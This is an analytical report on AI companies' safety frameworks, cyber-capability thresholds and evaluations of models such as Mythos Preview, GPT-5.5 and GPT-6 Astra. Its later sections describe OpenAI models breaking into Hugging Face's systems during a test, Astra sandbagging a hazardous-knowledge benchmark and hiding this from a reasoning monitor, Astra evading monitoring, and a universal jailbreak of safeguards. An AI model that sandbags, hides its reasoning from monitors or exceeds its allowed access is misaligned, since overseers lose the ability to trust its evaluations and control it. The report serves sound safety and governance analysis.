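Williams and Freund were initially negative about version 3.0, especially the loss of the implied promise to pause, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and relying on the exception. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The reports cover public models and the most capable models used inside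 the company, and Anthropic must explain in them why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Williams and Freund still wanted firmer commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval before deploying models above a certain level. They feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without becoming more open.

In May 2026, three months after the rewrite, Anthropic made a change that supports the worry about self-assessment. Its threshold for novel weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new version covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reported that Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that its models might give significant help to relevant attackers, but judged that they did not meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old threshold.

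The change made the policy stricter in some respects. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new wording requires only comparable damage and uses a fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic says it made the change to match the threat more closely, which is plausible. But when a company can redefine a threshold while its models are approaching it, someone else needs to judge whether the new definition is better.

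A test can sometimes provide a check on such judgements. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had completed this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. Anthropic graded itself, but it had set the terms of the comparison in February. The standard can also rise as the outsiders improve, so it should stay useful longer than a fixed score.

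External review is the main check on the arguments. Anthropic must get a review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold, and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but may criticise the reasoning, conclusions and redactions.

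Williams and Freund had objected that these conditions were too narrow. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request a review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust did not use this power for the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz urged the Trust to use it next time and complained that Anthropic had conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

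Anthropic has nevertheless invited outside reviews that its rules did not require, and one from May 2026 shows why they are useful. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. It found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of acceleration, not full automation.

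An outside reviewer can find such mistakes more easily in a written argument than in a bare score, but the public may still see little of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have a second opinion from people who saw the data, which is much better than Anthropic's word alone, but they cannot check either opinion.

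The November decision also exposed a gap in the review rules. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of models it expects to build, but the rules require a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed it. Read literally, they would let Anthropic publish its next Risk Report without a review if it concluded that none of the models covered had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could close the gap by requiring a review whenever it declares the threshold met.

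It has not yet done so. The policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current. More changes seem likely. Anthropic wrote in its 2 November filing that it was considering a revision to keep humans in control of developing frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It also plans to propose policies on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Neither plan appears to include a threshold for hacking, and Mowshowitz found it odd that hacking was left out of the core risks.

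## Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5: different duties for similar hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with extra safeguards. The two models did about equally well on several hacking tests, but only OpenAI's safety framework imposed duties for that ability. Anthropic restricted its model more tightly even though its Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for hacking.

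### The 32-step network exercise

The most direct comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its exercise, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The exercise requires a model to plan and carry out a long operation, whereas most hacking benchmarks test one skill at a time.

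AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer checkpoint (a version saved during the model's development) finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

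The published figures for GPT-5.5 differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives 1 of 10, and AISI's later report gives 3 of 10. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 of 10 and cites the system card for that figure.

| Source of the figures | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's first report and OpenAI's system card | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
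| AISI's later report | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Anterola and colleagues | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The fairest comparison is 6 with 3, because both figures come from the same AISI report. Ten attempts are too few to separate the models. If they were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time. Their scores on other tests were also close. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks from the security company Irregular, Mythos Preview succeeded 29% of the time and GPT-5.5 26%. But the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was probably somewhat stronger, because it also finished AISI's second network exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had managed.

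The difference between checkpoints matters for any rule that relies on testing before release. Anthropic gave its partners the stronger checkpoint, so AISI's first published score understated that checkpoint's ability.

The exercise's simulated network has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the models were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a larger budget would probably raise their scores.

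AISI's shorter hacking tasks had nearly stopped being useful. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate how long a task the models could handle. AISI is now building exercises with active defenders.

### What OpenAI's framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High for cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many cyberattacks people can carry out. As with biology, OpenAI must then protect the model from theft and have safeguards against misuse before release. For hacking, it must also guard against the model itself misbehaving before using it widely inside the company. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI must again halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

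OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High but below Critical. The model passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network scenarios, up from 11 for GPT-5.4. The standard is lenient because passing a scenario requires only one success in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds 5% of the time on a scenario would pass it more often than not. GPT-5.5 had also saturated OpenAI's set of professional-level hacking puzzles.

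To rule out Critical, OpenAI used a much harder test, giving GPT-5.5 a large computing budget to look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. The model kept up research campaigns for several days and found credible leads, but never produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI counted this as evidence that the model was High but not Critical. Such a test is far from saturated, though a failure might also mean that the testers had not found the best way to use the model.

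OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 as High, although neither ever finished AISI's exercise. GPT-5.5's results led OpenAI to strengthen safeguards it already had. Anterola and colleagues simplify this history when they present GPT-5.5 as an example of a threshold working properly, in which a test result crossed a line set in advance and safeguards followed.

Those safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring of conversations, and action against suspicious accounts. OpenAI also expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that loosens restrictions for security professionals who have verified their identity.

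The framework left OpenAI to decide whether these measures were good enough. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Other outside testers found that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had confirmed. The public had only partial evidence that the safeguards required by OpenAI's threshold were sufficient.

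### What Anthropic chose to do

Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos Preview that it decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. The card also says that this decision "does not stem from" the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in a passage quoted by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*. Anthropic instead offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. The programme included up to $100 million in usage credits.

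The policy that Anthropic presents as its main safety framework did not require the company to restrict Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic may have had written commitments on hacking elsewhere. The system card covers tests under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and California's law requires large developers to address catastrophic risks that include some cyberattacks.

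In June, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a few trusted partners. This resembled OpenAI's combination of filtered public access and a programme for vetted defenders. The two companies' approaches had converged within about two months, although only one company had a cyber threshold.

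This is some evidence that a company can act responsibly without a threshold, but a voluntary decision is less dependable than a required one. If a competitor had been about to release a similar model to everyone, Anthropic could have done the same without breaking its policy. Customers and regulators also couldn't know in advance what level of hacking ability would lead Anthropic to hold a model back.

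### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, or ways to take advantage of a known flaw.

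Saturation had hidden some of this difference. Scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were close to the maximum. Some comparisons also used the weaker early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The gap became clearer after researchers published harder tests of exploit development and AISI tested the version that partners were using.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding new vulnerabilities. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much funding.

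Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability in curl and reported several false positives. The software had already been heavily audited and checked with several AI scanners. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false positive rate of about 30% with Mythos and two other models. The rate fell when the company gave the models more information about the systems they were searching. Epoch AI still thought that one of Mythos Preview's main advantages over older models was its lower false positive rate, which saves experts time.

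The size of the jump in ability matters less for a safety threshold than it did for the public argument about hype. Podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, argued that the response should depend on a model's absolute ability and on the trend. A model that improves slightly on a dangerous predecessor is still dangerous, while a model far ahead of trend can be harmless. Wiblin added that nobody has a good benchmark for the ability that worried people most, finding serious unknown flaws in essential software.

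### Three companies' thresholds

| Company and level | What the model must be able to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy described sophisticated attacks as a possible serious risk, and version 3.0 dropped the category | – |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Give enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
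| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Not stated |

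Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1, still lists hacking among its misuse risks. In an April 2026 update to a post on the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it was adding "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels require some assessment and mitigation once a risk is significant but not yet critical. Without such levels, a threshold for severe harm can leave a company with no duties until a model is already very dangerous.

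OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's level depends on how much harm the model would add, so a model can reach one without reaching the other. Suppose a model can break into company networks without help, but only a few vetted security teams can use it. It has the ability described in OpenAI's definition regardless of who has access, but it might add very little expected harm because few attackers could reach it.

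Conversely, a model that writes convincing scam emails might add a lot of harm by making fraud cheaper for thousands of criminals, even if it could not break into a network. Google DeepMind's wording would cover this if the total harm were severe enough, but OpenAI's might not, because both of its examples concern technical attacks.

Applying an outcome threshold to hacking requires estimating how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

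### Expected harm from one type of attack

Anterola and colleagues try to express both kinds of threshold in the same unit. They credit Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) with the idea of using risk estimates to decide where capability thresholds should be, without letting those estimates alone decide whether a company may release a model. Their calculation is:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

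added harm = (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI) × exposure

Exposure reflects how openly the company releases the model. The paper uses almost 0 for a model that stays inside the company, 1 for public access through the company's servers, and 2 for open weights, because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

One of the paper's ten types of attack is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment. The paper assumes that without AI there are 50,000 attempts a year, half of them succeed, and each success costs $4 million. That gives a baseline of $100 billion. It then assumes that a model like Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these succeed, as in AISI's exercise:

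50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

This calculation counts only the extra attempts and assumes existing attackers behave as before. The table shows how the answer changes with other inputs. The first two changes use the paper's estimates directly, the last three use its exposure figures, and the others test assumptions the paper holds fixed.

| Change to the calculation | Added harm per year |
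|---|---|
| None | $12 billion |
| 20% of the extra attempts succeed, the paper's figure for GPT-5.5 | $4 billion |
| 8.4% succeed, from multiplying the chances of each stage of an attack | $1.7 billion |
| Attackers must first get into the network, with a 60% chance | $7.2 billion |
| The AI-assisted attempts replace existing ones instead of adding to them | $2 billion |
| Existing attackers also use the model, and 60% of their attempts succeed | $32 billion |
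| Open weights | $24 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $6.6 billion |
| Access for vetted users only | $0.1 billion |

The success rate matters a great deal, but the paper's two estimates of it differ by a factor of seven. The higher one comes from AISI's exercise and the lower one from expert estimates of each stage. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy but don't resolve it. The exercise probably overstates the success rate against real companies, because the model starts inside a network that nobody is defending. The lower estimate is also less reliable because the experts were considering smaller companies and a different kind of attack.

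### What the totals can support

The ten types of attack add up to $67.9 billion a year for a model like Mythos Preview with public access. Anterola and colleagues compare this total with the $1 billion figure in the California and New York laws. They treat that figure only as a rough reference point, because the laws apply it to a single incident, while their total covers more than two million mostly small incidents over a year.

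The choice of reference point can change the conclusion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe economic damage as hundreds of billions of dollars, so $67.9 billion a year would fall short, even though it is 68 times the figure in the state laws.

Hacking ability also has little effect on the total. About $49.7 billion comes from phishing, fraud, simple malware and ransomware against small businesses, none of which AISI's exercise measures. The paper's total would still be $49.9 billion for a model that never finished the exercise, compared with $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5. The calculation puts all three models far above $1 billion, so it cannot help decide which of them needs extra safeguards. A weaker model would probably also be less useful for fraud, but the paper keeps that part of the estimate fixed.

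Release conditions make a much larger difference. Based on the paper's exposure figures, GPT-5.5 behind public safety filters would add about $33 billion of harm a year, while Mythos Preview, restricted to vetted users, would add about $0.3 billion. The release that OpenAI's framework allowed would therefore add about a hundred times as much harm as Anthropic's voluntarily restricted one.

That comparison depends on guesses, however. Anterola and colleagues call the inputs illustrative, and no measurements support the exposure figures. If vetting were about three times less effective than they assume, restricted access to Mythos Preview would also exceed $1 billion. They suggest auditing how often unsuitable users pass identity checks, how often attackers get around filters, and how well companies protect model weights. These measurements would be useful even if nobody used the formula.

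The starting figure is also uncertain. The ten baselines add up to $500 billion because the authors chose them to match an outside estimate of global cybercrime costs, which has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The results scale with that total, so the ransomware figure could be from $2.4 billion to $24 billion even if no other input changes.

The calculation also leaves out the benefits to defenders, which were the purpose of Project Glasswing. To test the effect of this omission, the paper assumes that defensive AI prevents 75% of the added harm from the simpler attacks, which lowers the total to $30.7 billion. Preventing all of that harm would still leave about $18 billion. Better defences against sophisticated attacks could reduce the total further, but the paper does not estimate their effect.

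### A common minimum for every company

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that does not depend on these dollar figures. A company would have to apply stronger safeguards once its model could complete AISI's exercise from start to finish using at most 100 million tokens. They chose this exercise because it was not saturated, measured a whole attack, and came from an outside body. Cybench, an older hacking benchmark, was saturated, with top models scoring about 93%. Higher thresholds would cover finding flaws without help and breaking into well-defended systems.

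Both April models would have crossed the common minimum, so both companies would have had the same basic duty. That would remove some of the pressure to match the competitor with the weakest rules. But the minimum would have triggered safeguards later than OpenAI's own policy did, because OpenAI had already applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, which never finished the exercise. A company can be stricter than the minimum, though it may be tempted to treat the minimum as enough.

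The statistical rule should also be revised. The paper requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky result, but a single success always meets this condition with the method it names. For 1 success in 10 attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%. A rule requiring the lower end to be above 5% would need three successes in ten. Based on AISI's first results, Mythos Preview would have met that rule and GPT-5.5 would not.

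The opposite error is more worrying for safety. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. Its developer could then treat it as below the threshold, even though an attacker could keep trying until an attempt succeeded. Running 50 attempts would cut the chance of missing such a model to about 0.5%, but would cost five times as much.

Nobody could currently enforce the threshold. California can penalise a company for breaking the company's own framework, but not for leaving out a threshold that its competitors have. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to California's law could eventually provide the authority to enforce it.

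### Why the method stops short for biology

The same formula does not yet produce a usable number for biological weapons. Cybercrime is common enough that researchers can compare their estimates with surveys and incident reports. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts can estimate the number of attempts, success rates and casualties, but cannot check those estimates against past events.

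Anterola and colleagues also found no unsaturated, independently validated biology test that covered the whole process. Models have improved most on written knowledge, but the hardest stages depend more on physical work and practical skill. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so more help with an easy stage achieves little. Raising one stage's chance of success from 90% to 100% increases the overall chance by only about 11%.

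They propose that a future threshold should require evidence of uplift at the stages that hold attackers back. For example, it could apply when simulations based on expert estimates suggest that a model at least doubles the overall chance of success, using the 90th percentile of the results to allow for uncertainty. These expert estimates do not exist yet.

They saw no practical way to estimate harm from automated AI research, so they propose a threshold based on the pace of progress, set at five times the past rate for at least three months. They measure progress with a combined benchmark score and calculate that Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the past rate.

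## GPT-6 Astra: the first Critical cybersecurity rating

In April 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 below Critical, the top level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, because the model had not carried out a complete attack on well-defended software. Four months later OpenAI could no longer rule out that level for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached Critical, and on 3 September it released the model to the public with extra safeguards.

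### From High to Critical in seven months

In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a staged system and retrieve a hidden text. The success rate of OpenAI's models on these challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* still rated the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex below High for cybersecurity.

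GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached this level, but applied the same safeguards as if it had, because it could not rule this out. Chief executive Sam Altman left out this caveat when he called it the first OpenAI model "that hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported.

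In the August announcement, OpenAI applied the same reasoning one level higher. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. A model reaches that level if it can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from a high-level goal.

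| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex might be High | Release with refusal training, automated monitoring, vetted access to advanced functions and action against abusive accounts |
| 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Isolated test environments, stronger protection of the weights, monitoring of all Astra's work with tools, and a pause for activities that did not meet the new rules |
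| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient | Advanced cyber functions only for a small group of testers at first |
| 3 September | – | Public release |

### How much the threshold delayed

OpenAI also paused some training in the summer of 2026, partly because of the threshold and partly because OpenAI models, not including Astra, had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, cites both this incident and the doubts about Astra. By then, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

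Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) tied the two-week pause to the incident. The company restarted a large training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, but still held back some smaller experiments.

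The 7 August finding led OpenAI to extend its monitoring, which already covered training and evaluations that used tools, to everything Astra did with tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Eleven days after the finding, OpenAI still had to move many Astra workloads to more secure systems.

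OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, although its framework requires a halt to development at Critical until the company has specified suitable safeguards. This may have been consistent with the rule, because OpenAI had the safeguards by the time it concluded that the model was Critical. In February, however, OpenAI had treated a model fully as High while still unsure whether it had reached that level. If doubt about Critical triggers only part of the response, a company can avoid a full halt by delaying its conclusion until its safeguards are ready.

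### A perfect score and a new test

OpenAI had used its internal capture-the-flag challenges and a benchmark called CVE-Bench to assess the High level, but it retired both because models had saturated them.

Some in the security industry had given up on such tests earlier. David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, told Axios that by the last quarter of 2025 the company considered public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless" (Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Armadin sells continuous AI-run security testing, so it benefits if customers distrust standard benchmarks. The article also mentions a new benchmark from Irregular, which has a similar interest because it tests models for developers and governments.

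Slater's verdict does not fit all the newer benchmarks. Astra scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to the security vendor Penligent's table of OpenAI's results. But OpenAI's decision to retire its older tests supports him, and OpenAI doesn't sell replacements. Slater also said Armadin's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. If so, a developer's own scores may be well below what a skilled team can get from a model.

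Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the newer tests, even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading OpenAI model, scored 78.5%. The test contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a description and the fix, and has five attempts to develop a working attack. One success earns full marks, and partial progress earns some credit.

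A perfect score on this test does not require a perfect model. If attempts are independent and every flaw is equally hard, then:

chance of a perfect score = (1 − (1 − success rate per attempt)⁵)⁴¹

A model that succeeds in only 56% of its attempts would have an even chance of scoring 100%, so it could get the same score as a model that never fails.

OpenAI also suspected contamination. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra could not exploit the intended flaw but succeeded with another published flaw that it recalled. To reduce the role of memory, OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all made public after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on this set, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored less than 12%.

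The drop from 100% to 39% overstates the effect of contamination, because OpenAI describes the new results as rates of complete success, without partial credit, and the newer flaws may be harder. Comparing the models is more informative. Astra scored about 1.3 times as high as Sol on the original benchmark and more than three times as high on the new set, so the original benchmark's ceiling had hidden much of Astra's lead. The exact ratio on the new set is uncertain because, with only 20 flaws, a score of 39% could have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

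OpenAI also adopted SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how programs function without seeing their source code. To avoid contamination, its makers wrote 19 private programs that no model could have seen. The benchmark was still nearly saturated in the first system card in which OpenAI used it. Astra solved 99.2% of the 262 tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

### Why unknown flaws can rule a capability in

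While working on the 20 recent flaws, Astra found and used two others that nobody had reported. In a laboratory test, OpenAI's security experts then asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

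Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts later realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. Astra succeeded against the public version after another 12 hours. It also developed a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

In these trials, OpenAI observed the dangerous ability directly, whereas a benchmark score needs a further argument to connect it to that ability. Astra could not have memorised the answers, because nobody had published them. The targets were real products, so the experts did not have to assume that a simplified puzzle was realistic, and they could check whether the attack worked. One working attack proves that the model can sometimes do the task. GPT-5.5 had failed a similar exercise, so the method can also distinguish between models.

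These trials still leave some doubt about whether Astra met the first condition for Critical, which refers to "many" well-defended systems. Two products may not count as many, and outsiders cannot judge how well defended they were because OpenAI withheld their names to protect users. OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions Astra met, although its summary of the finding closely follows the first.

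Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* broadens the evidence but supports a more cautious conclusion. It covers 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in several widely used products. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. In one browser test, the testers had switched off a major protection. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation and thanked it for its "commitment to testing and security", which makes the less flattering findings more credible.

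Different targets, time limits or definitions of "hardened" could explain why OpenAI's experts saw successes that Irregular did not. Seven failures are weak evidence of inability, since a model with a 35% chance of solving each challenge would fail all seven about one time in 20. Irregular's difficulty ratings are also imperfect, because Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones. OpenAI's rating seems reasonable on this evidence, but it depends on how one interprets "many" and "hardened".

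OpenAI has no comparable evidence in biology, where testers cannot safely let a model carry out the harm. It treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution. Astra scored above the cut-off on three of four tests, though OpenAI thought two of those three might be saturated. On one test, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, well below the 80% cut-off. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to allow for hidden ability, which raised the score to 90%.

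Direct success also removes the worry about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because a model cannot produce a working attack by holding back. Low scores, however, have become harder to trust. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to conceal the underperformance, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the affected answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging. These experiments don't show that Astra underperforms without instructions, but low scores were an important part of the evidence for rating it below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement.

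### OpenAI's verdict on its own safeguards

The framework let OpenAI release a Critical model without outside approval if its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The company's leaders decided that the safeguards met this standard, on the recommendation of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The leaders and the group both relied on an internal report, and OpenAI has published only a summary of it.

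OpenAI strengthened Astra's refusals, set stricter limits for accounts it considered high-risk, and introduced a system that can stop the model if it takes unauthorised actions. It first gave advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the limits would also block some legitimate security work. They could also slow or stop unrelated tasks.

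Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker making ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. That calculation leaves out OpenAI's other filters, which would block some of the answers, and an attacker would usually need many useful answers to complete an operation.

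Monitoring of Astra's behaviour relies partly on reading the model's reasoning, but OpenAI found that Astra could control what it revealed there better than Sol could. When told to do this in tests, Astra sometimes escaped detection. AISI also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would succeed. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

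OpenAI released Astra to the public 27 days after the announcement that the model might be Critical. The rating changed how OpenAI developed and released the model, but did not keep it off the market for long.

The Critical rating also left OpenAI without a higher level to watch for. In November, OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If every new model gets the top rating, OpenAI can no longer use the rating to tell when safeguards need to be stronger. The EU's Code of Practice requires at least one risk tier that a developer's models have not reached. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has nearly the same definition as Critical, so the company seems to need a new tier.

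### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

Independent evidence on the second condition for Critical came almost three months after Astra's release. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on Zero Energy, a simulated network representing a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has stronger security than the 32-step exercise that Mythos Preview first completed in April, and its designers had not deliberately included a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that they built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

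| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines used that figure, but it is far from typical. AISI also reported that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier exercises.

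AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could do with them. The models had no internet access, but a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started in the position of an attacker who had already gained a foothold.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. The setup error makes this conclusion less certain, because the second condition refers to an "end-to-end" attack and the error may have let the models skip part of the break-in. The results are still strong evidence of what the models can do once inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

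### How long simulated networks can last

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did. Pass rates on the network no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but the newer one is almost three times as fast and costs less than half as much per success. These differences matter for safety because cheaper attacks let people with less money attack more targets. But they do not show whether either model could break into a better-defended network.

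AISI's earlier research suggests how far ahead designers would have to aim. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its previous estimate of 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that newer models had exceeded the faster trend too. On a steady trend:

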